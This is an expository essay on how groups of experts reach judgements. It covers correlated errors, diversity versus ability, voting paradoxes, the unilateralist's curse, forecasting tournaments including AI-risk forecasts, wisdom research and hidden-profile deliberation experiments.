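The cost of shared errors is easier to calculate when members estimate a quantity and the group takes the average. Let each member's error have variance σ², which is the average squared error if the errors centre on zero, and let any two members' errors have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n such estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

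m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the number of independent members that the group is worth. At r = 0.3, 11 members are worth 11/4, or 2.75. A thousand members are worth 3.33, and the limit is 1/r, since averaging cancels private errors but leaves the shared part untouched. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits and described them as tending to be "remarkably low".

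Experts on a new technology may well give correlated judgements, having taken similar courses, read the same papers and worked for the same few employers. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, list shared biases, backgrounds and experience among the causes of correlation. Correlation within the evidence itself may matter more. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled agreement between judges who rely on a set of cues, and found that the correlation among the cues was central to that agreement. If a dozen warning signs tend to rise and fall together, experts who weigh them quite differently will still give similar answers.

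Correlated experts can still beat independent amateurs. Suppose the standard deviation of an expert's error is 10 and that of an amateur's is 30. If the errors of eleven experts have a correlation of r = 0.3, their average has a variance of 100/2.75, or about 36. The average of eleven independent amateurs has a variance of 900/11, or about 82. The formula therefore supports looking for experts with different training and evidence, but only weakly supports replacing experts with people who know less.

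Members' votes can also become correlated when members defer to one person. In a standard model, each member copies an opinion leader with probability q and otherwise votes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this kind of influence into ordinary measures of correlation. If everyone is equally reliable, the votes of two followers have correlation q², so copying the leader 55% of the time produces an r of about 0.3.

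Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case of experts trained alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small language model answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before exchanging anything, and 30 gave about as much variety as one. Their first answers to mathematical word problems varied more. On these problems, 30 copies that each reconsidered alone were worth about six in variety, but 30 that debated were worth only 1.8. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling on variety. Variety is an imperfect measure, because copies that agree may all be right, but Bertalanič and Fortuna also found a ceiling when they measured how far the copies were right or wrong on the same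 questions.

### When disagreement helps

Disagreement on a committee can look like a weakness, but when the group averages its members' estimates it can be an advantage. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised an identity that shows why:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of opinion.

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's mean. Suppose three advisers estimate how many months competitors will need to match a new AI model. They say 6, 9 and 18, and the answer turns out to be 10. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, with an average of 27. The mean estimate is 11, and the squared distances from it are 25, 4 and 49, so the spread is 26. The group's squared error is 27 − 26 = 1, which matches the best adviser's without anyone having to know in advance which adviser was best.

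The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of numbers. The squared error of the mean is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error. But more disagreement can make the group's estimate worse. If a fourth adviser says 31, the spread rises from 26 to 94.5, but the average individual squared error rises from 27 to 130.5, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 36. A different opinion reduces the group's squared error only if it adds more to the spread than to the average individual squared error.

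Doing better than the average member is also a fairly low standard. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) examined almost 10,000 cases from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economic forecasters and found that the crowd beat every individual in less than 2% of them. In a later analysis of the survey, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), the combined forecasts were off by about 20% on average, compared with 15% for the winner of each contest and 31% for a standard statistical method. But the winner is known only after the outcome, so a government that needs a forecast today can do better than the combined one only if the same people keep winning and it can identify them.

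### Diversity and ability

Averaging works well for forecasts, but many committees are searching for a solution, and their members can build on each other's partial successes. Page and Lu Hong of Loyola University reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a randomly chosen team could beat a team of the best individuals.

Their simulation has 2,000 positions in a circle, each with a random value, and the aim is to find the highest. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It looks ahead by its first step and moves there if the value is higher, then tries its next step, and so on until none of the three leads to a higher value. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. Hong and Page had ten random solvers work together, each continuing from where another got stuck, and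 did the same with the ten that performed best alone. The random team did better. Hong and Page attributed this to the best solvers being similar and so getting stuck in the same places. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* made clear that diversity here means different ways of representing and attacking a problem, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age.

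Hong and Page also offered a theorem to support the claim that diversity trumps ability, a claim Page later wrote was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as stated, then repaired the theorem and argued that the new version was trivial. Its assumptions imply that no solver working alone always finds the best solution, that all of them together always do, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. If there are six kinds of solver, fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, so they will succeed. The best fifty out of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind, so they will sometimes fail. The result follows, but it relies on a pool with many copies of each solver, and committees are not chosen from such pools.

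Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed that diversity explained it. Hong and Page scored the diversity of two solvers by counting the places in which their lists differed. If diversity caused the success, teams with the highest possible score should have done better still, but they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. This test is less decisive than her criticism of the theorem, because the score counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps, so a team that maximises it may not be diverse.

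The simulation also depends heavily on its random landscape, where good positions are no more likely than bad ones to have good neighbours. On smoother landscapes, with the other settings unchanged, teams of the best performers win. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when. A government therefore cannot cite Hong and Page as a reason to prefer varied committee members to skilled ones. It can still reasonably doubt the value of adding a tenth expert who gets stuck in the same places as the other nine.

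### Safe, useful and rejected

A committee can contradict itself even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three people agree that a technology should go ahead only if it is both safe and useful, and they vote as follows.

| Member | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Should it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No |
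| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three committee members may agree that a technology should be accepted if it is both safe and useful, yet find it safe by two votes to one, find it useful by two votes to one, and reject it by two votes to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2004) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that clever voting rules cannot remove it altogether. They had already proved that no procedure always gives consistent results if it accepts whatever consistent opinions the members hold, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

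The committee can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on safety and usefulness and letting the conclusion follow, or by voting only on the conclusion. The choice affects how cautious the committee is. Suppose each of the three members has an independent 70% chance of being right on each question. If the technology is safe and useful, voting on the two questions approves it 61% of the time, while voting directly on the conclusion approves it 49% of the time. If it is useful but unsafe, the first method wrongly approves it 17% of the time and the second 11%. The direct vote is therefore better when a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong refusal, but it leaves the committee unable to give reasons backed by a majority. When the two methods would give different results, a chair who knows the members' opinions can determine the result by choosing the method.

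### When anyone can act and when anyone can block

A vote only helps if the losers accept the result, but with many technologies any one of several actors can go ahead alone. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done so and had not, but one was enough, and rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem that arises even when everyone means well.

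Suppose a project is harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial and going ahead. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 20 actors and a 5% chance each, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, although a majority of the same actors would almost never approve the project. Bostrom and colleagues describe this problem, the unilateralist's curse, as the reverse side of Condorcet's theorem. A group's average estimate tends to become more accurate as the group grows, but its most optimistic estimate moves further above the truth, and when anyone can act alone, the project goes ahead if the most optimistic actor thinks it beneficial.

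Shared errors make a vote less reliable, but they reduce the danger when any one actor can act alone. If all 20 actors always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would be only 5%.

One remedy is for each actor to be more cautious than their own estimate suggests, because being the only one in favour is evidence of a mistake. In a version of the model where the true value and each actor's error both have a standard deviation of 1, an actor who is alone should go ahead if the project's estimated value is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. Few people could do this calculation for a real technology, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing institutions or to a majority vote, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". But a company that intends to go ahead whatever the result has no reason to respect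 such a vote, so the norm may restrain only the actors who were already careful.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against restraint. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some bias towards action did them good. Both replies are speculative. A stronger reply is that past leaks and heresies include nothing comparable to the accidental release of a pandemic virus, so they cannot show that acting alone would be worth that risk.

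Requiring everyone's consent prevents unilateral action but makes it easier to block good projects by mistake. If a project is beneficial and each of 20 members has an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions.

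A committee can choose a rule between these extremes. If at least four of 20 members must object to stop a project, the chance of wrongly blocking a good one falls to about 1.6%. A harmful project would pass only if at least 17 members misjudged it, which would practically never happen if their errors were independent. If the errors are shared, all 20 members can make the same mistake, and neither this rule nor a veto for every member offers much protection. Giving every member a veto may still be sensible for an irreversible step when waiting would do little harm, since the supporters of a blocked project can try again.

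### Applying the mathematics to a single decision

Condorcet's theorem applies only when one option is correct regardless of what the group decides. The question of whether an AI model can break into a certain kind of software meets this condition. Whether the model's benefits justify the danger depends partly on values, and philosophers dispute whether questions of that kind have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard people had agreed on beforehand would be enough for the theorem to apply. If a society had settled how much risk it would accept for how much benefit, a committee could be right or wrong about whether a project met that standard. Without such an agreement, members who vote differently may want different things, in which case adding members will not make the group more likely to reach a correct answer.

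The assumption about competence is no easier to check. A 60% success rate describes someone's record over many similar cases, and with an unprecedented technology it is unclear which earlier cases are similar. A panel with an excellent record on ordinary laboratory accidents might be worse than chance on self-spreading organisms. Nobody could tell from a single decision whether its members tend to be right 60% of the time or 40%, and if the figure were 40%, a larger panel would be more likely to reach the wrong answer. The available evidence may also be too thin to settle the matter, in which case even an unlimited number of competent people could be wrong.

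Experts make correlated errors because they are alike, and a shared financial interest in going ahead would increase the correlation. Estimating this correlation, r, takes many judgements by the same people on questions with known answers. Without that record, even a unanimous vote is hard to interpret. Suppose the odds that a technology is safe start at even, and each of 11 committee members is right 60% of the time whether it is safe or not. A unanimous vote that it is safe raises the odds to 1.5¹¹ to 1, or about 86 to 1, if the members' errors are independent, but only to 1.5 to 1 if they all repeat one opinion.

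Simple majority voting also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Suppose wrongly releasing a technology would be 100 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. Release is then justified only if the odds that it is safe are better than 100 to 1. A six to five vote by independent members gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and even a unanimous vote of 11 falls just short of 100 to 1.

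## Tests of individual experts: forecasting and wisdom

Applying Condorcet's theorem to a real committee requires knowing how often its members are right, and nobody has tracked this for most advisers. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, began tracking it for political experts. At about the same time, psychologists in Berlin began trying to measure wisdom.

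### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. He collected their predictions for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains the method in notes also titled *Expert Political judgment*. For each question, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock ended up with 82,361 probabilities, which at three per question amount to about 27,000 answers, though writers often call each probability a prediction.

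Tetlock compared the experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts, which would give all three outcomes the same chance, and with simple rules such as predicting more of the same. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the rules. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big theory, did worse than the chimpanzee. Those he called foxes, who drew on many smaller ideas and doubted themselves more, beat the chimpanzee and sometimes the rules, though not by much. Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. A government that fills a panel with well-known names may therefore be choosing worse forecasters.

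Popular summaries often exaggerate Tetlock's result by saying that experts are no better than chimpanzees. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports an objection from Bryan Caplan, who had argued that experts should have more influence. Tetlock's questions were hard, and all three possible answers were usually plausible. Experts therefore got no credit for being able to rule out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, which a chimpanzee choosing at random could not do.

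Summaries also tend to omit the Berkeley undergraduates who answered some of the same questions and did far worse than the experts. The people who matched the specialists were mostly experts from other fields who followed the news, so knowledge helped, but only up to about the level of a well-informed outsider. The comparison with simple rules is harder to dismiss, and Collins thinks it is the fairer standard.

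### Superforecasters

A tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, provided good evidence that some people forecast consistently better than others. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics over the next month to a year. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

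The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to "yes" and "no", so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and one who gives 80% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Always saying 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

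The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. Each year it picked out roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites a study in which Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters stayed ahead over several years. If they had been picked out by luck, most would have fallen back to the average the next year. Part of their lead may have come from being put in teams with one another. The questions were also all of one kind, with answers due within a year.

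The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information rests on a comparison of combined forecasts, so it says little about how one superforecaster compares with one analyst. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited superforecasters with the result, but later credited the project's best method of combining forecasts, which drew on many participants, weighted them by their records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, so some of the difference may be due to how the forecasts were combined.

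### When to trust an expert's intuition

Tetlock's experts may have lacked skill, or the task may have been too hard for anyone. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out a way to tell the difference. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition and Klein for studying how well firefighters use it, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning from experience requires immediate and accurate feedback.

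Nurses caring for newborn babies met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how they would do, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

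Only some of the work of steering a new technology meets these conditions. An engineer who attacks an AI model's safeguards learns within minutes whether the attack worked and can try thousands of variations, so her hunch that a filter will fail deserves some trust. The executives who decide whether to release the model get neither this practice nor prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be expert at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging unpaid invoices but bad at judging signs of fraud. The engineer's skill is therefore little evidence that she would make a good executive.

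Experts can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a government that speeds up a weapons programme because it senses that a rival is racing may start the race itself and then see it as proof that its suspicion was right.

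However, the conditions apply to intuition, which Kahneman and Klein regard as a form of recognition. People can also reason about things they have never encountered, as Bethe did when he calculated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

Later evidence suggests that Kahneman and Klein went too far in concluding from Tetlock's work that long-term forecasting of large historical developments is "simply impossible". In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Nuclear weapons spread slowly and need large, visible facilities, so this result is encouraging mainly for technologies that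 share those traits.

Experts are also inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the past judgements of each of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from personality test results. When he tried the formulas on new patients, they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula applies the same rule every time. A body that licenses hundreds of similar laboratories could build such formulas from its past decisions, but a body facing the first technology of its kind has no past decisions to use.

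### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock helps to lead, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers to humanity up to 2100. From June to October they made forecasts alone, argued in teams and revised their answers, with cash rewards for persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

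Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

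In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

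The disagreement may have had little to do with AI itself. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts who differ over whether AI will transform society are mostly relying on different assumptions about history, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". If Fisher and Severini are right, the AI experts' technical knowledge and the superforecasters' experience of short-term questions were both less of an advantage than they seemed.

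The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have held unusual views. The wording of such questions can also greatly change the answers. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested it on them.

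### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, an advantage similar to the one Page's identity gives averages, but it still did not beat the rule that the trend would continue.

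Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
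| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result alone favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, but the results are not independent, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

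The superforecasters did better than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. In both fields the superforecasters had expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI. The two groups' equal overall scores may therefore depend on which questions the institute asked. Expecting little change wins most tournaments, but it is likely to fail when a transformative technology arrives, because such a technology breaks with the past.

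These results do not show which group was right about extinction, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run danger. A government deciding whether to plan for a 3% risk or a 0.38% risk could not find the answer by asking whoever had the best record.

### The expert panel of 2026

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly for three years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

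The panel has repeated the 2022 mistake of forecasting too cautiously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded that AI's recent performance on benchmarks suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This happened even though the panel's experts had newer information than earlier forecasters and knew those forecasters had been too cautious.

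In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which it defined demandingly as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group, at least on this question.

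The same survey asked about a benchmark run by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours. AI had improved so much that there might be no clear result against which to score the forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds that all of them have brought their estimates forward in recent years and that none looks especially reliable.

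The questions can also mislead. One described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at that time. *A major flaw*, a critique posted in 2025, argued that even the slowest scenario was close to general intelligence. Another critic pointed out that the answers were not probabilities. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting its report.

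AI may soon make good forecasts less scarce. In February 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI systems to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection could still be right.

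### Measuring wisdom

Forecasting tests don't measure what most people mean by wisdom. Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development defined wisdom as expert knowledge of how to conduct and understand life. They asked people to think aloud about a problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married at once. Trained raters then scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to handle its problems, awareness of people's circumstances, tolerance of different values, and the ability to recognise and manage uncertainty. Someone who simply said that 15 was too young would score low. Someone who scored higher might ask whether the girl was seriously ill or came from a culture where early marriage was normal.

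In a 1990 study by Jacqui Smith and Baltes, 60 professionals each answered four such problems, and raters judged only 5% of the 240 answers wise. Older people did no better than younger ones, so seniority is a poor guide to wisdom. Reputation may be a better guide. In 1995, Baltes, Staudinger and colleagues found that a small group of public figures nominated as wise did at least as well as clinical psychologists, who usually score well.

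The 5% figure, which seems to support the scarcity objection, depends on where the researchers set the threshold. It also describes answers given on one occasion, and Staudinger and Baltes found in 1996 that people could score higher after talking a problem over with someone they knew. The criteria are open to dispute too. A person with firm religious convictions could lose marks on tolerance of different values and reasonably reply that the test rewards people who share the researchers' outlook.

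In 1998 the psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed a definition of wisdom that is closer to what guiding a technology requires. He defined it as using what one knows for the common good, by balancing one's own interests, other people's and those of the wider community over both the short and the long term. He also argued that clever people are prone to particular kinds of foolishness, such as believing that they know everything or that nothing can harm them. An AI executive who followed his account would weigh her company's survival against the safety of people who never use its products. But the theory does not specify how much weight each should get. Two people who both aim at the common good can still disagree about whether to release a model, and a psychologist who rated one as wiser would be taking a side in that disagreement.

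Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo found that the same person reasons more or less wisely depending on the situation. In experiments he and Ethan Kross published in 2014, people in long-term relationships imagined that either their own partner or a friend's had been unfaithful. They reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, showing more awareness of the limits of their knowledge and more interest in compromise and other people's points of view. Grossmann and Kross called this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who judged other people's disputes well but managed his own life badly. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own problem as an outsider would. In a 2016 diary study, Grossmann and colleagues found that people's reasoning about daily difficulties also varied considerably from one situation to the next.

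If wisdom depends on the situation, fewer people may be wise all the time, but many more may be capable of it under the right conditions. An executive whose fortune depends on a release is like the betrayed partner, and an outsider is like the friend. Removing a personal stake might therefore improve a decision as much as finding a wiser person to make it. This is an extrapolation, because Grossmann studied personal troubles, often imaginary ones. A disinterested outsider may also know too little about the technology.

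### What scarcity amounts to

According to the scarcity objection, the same person must have technical knowledge, an understanding of indirect effects, fairness and steadiness under pressure. If one adult in 20 had enough of each quality, and having one made a person no more likely to have another, one adult in 160,000 would have all four. In a country of 50 million adults, that is still more than 300 people, enough for several committees.

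These people would be hard to find. If the country gave everyone a test that was right 99% of the time, about 500,000 unsuitable people would pass, and only about one in 1,600 of those who passed would have all four qualities. The same test would work well on a shortlist where one candidate in 20 was suitable, since about 84% of those who passed would be suitable. But no existing test of wisdom is close to that accurate.

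Forecasting is the only one of these abilities with a reliable public record, and it is not the same as making good decisions. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of its danger differed by a factor of eight.

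A high score on a wisdom test does not show that someone would decide well in office. Participants in the Berlin studies talked for a few minutes about a fictional girl. A minister has to work out which question to ask, act on incomplete evidence and persuade people who may refuse to follow her. She is also penalised for changing her mind, whereas a forecaster who revises an estimate usually improves his score. Nobody seems to have measured forecasting, wisdom and decisions in office in the same people, so it is unclear how often those who do well at one also do well at the others.

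A government can look for these abilities in different people. It could get probabilities from people with good forecasting records and technical facts from engineers, and leave the decision to someone with no stake in the result. Each would be much easier to find than one person with all of these abilities. But they would have to tell one another what they knew, and the person deciding would have to listen to the others.

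## Experiments on groups that deliberate

### Choosing a student president

Dividing the work among a forecaster, an engineer and a disinterested decision-maker only helps if they pool what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested how well small groups do this. Psychology students at Miami University in Ohio read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, privately recorded which they preferred, and then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate's full description had 16 items. All three candidates had four bad points, but Candidate A was the best because A had eight good points while B and C had four each. The remaining items were neutral.

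In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each of the four members read only part of it, though together they had all of it. Psychologists call the second kind of task a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. The table shows how Stasser and Titus divided the information in one version.

| | Each member read | The group had in total |
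|---|---|---|
| A's good points | 2 | 8 |
| A's bad points | 4 | 4 |
| B's good points | 4 | 4 |
| B's bad points | 1 | 4 |

When every member had all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When the information was split among members, only 18% of the 38 groups did, although Stasser and Titus had warned them that members might have different information. In the version shown in the table, discussion raised individual support for B from 61% to 75%.

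Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four know will come up 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time, and a fact that one member knows will come up 40% of the time. On average the group will hear 3.2 of A's eight good points and 3.5 of his four bad ones. It will hear 3.5 of B's four good points and 1.6 of his four bad ones. B will therefore tend to look better even if nobody is stubborn or afraid to speak.

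Other psychologists have repeated the experiment many times. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information.

But groups that failed to pool their information still did about as well as a member picked at random would have done alone. In the version shown in the table, 25% of individuals preferred A before the discussion and 24% of groups chose him after it. When everyone had all the facts, 67% of individuals preferred A beforehand and 83% of groups chose him. Discussion worked much like a majority vote. Of the 25 groups in which three of the four members agreed at the start, 24 chose the majority's candidate. Mojzisch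 and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, also found that groups with hidden profiles did better than their average member, though worse than they could have.

A single decision-maker would not necessarily avoid this problem either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion that revealed all the facts. They still hardly ever identified the best candidate, because they had already formed a preference and judged the new facts in its favour. A minister who makes up her mind before reading her advisers' reports could make the same mistake.

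### Like-minded groups

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussion than before. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) studied it with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In both cities, discussion made people's views more extreme and reduced disagreement within the groups, so the views of the two cities' participants moved further apart.

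These issues have no agreed answers, so nobody can say that the citizens' judgement got worse after they talked. But to the extent that their views depended on facts, such as how much damage global warming would do, at most one of the two cities can have moved closer to the truth.

Group members can reasonably become more extreme after deliberating. Suppose a technology starts with even odds of being safe, and three committee members each have independent evidence that raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Once they pool their evidence, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so all three should put the chance at 77%. But if they had all read the same report, they should stay at 60%.

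The effect also depends on who takes part and what they read. Sunstein (2000) noted that the citizens' panels organised by the political scientist James Fishkin, which discuss balanced briefing materials, do not systematically polarise. A panel made up entirely of people who have spent their careers building a technology is more like the Boulder groups.

### Seeing other people's answers

People's opinions can converge even if they never speak to each other. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues in Zurich paid 144 students to estimate figures such as the population density of Switzerland, answering each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all of the individual answers, and some saw neither. Among those who saw other people's answers, estimates became more similar and confidence rose, but the collective estimates did not become more accurate.

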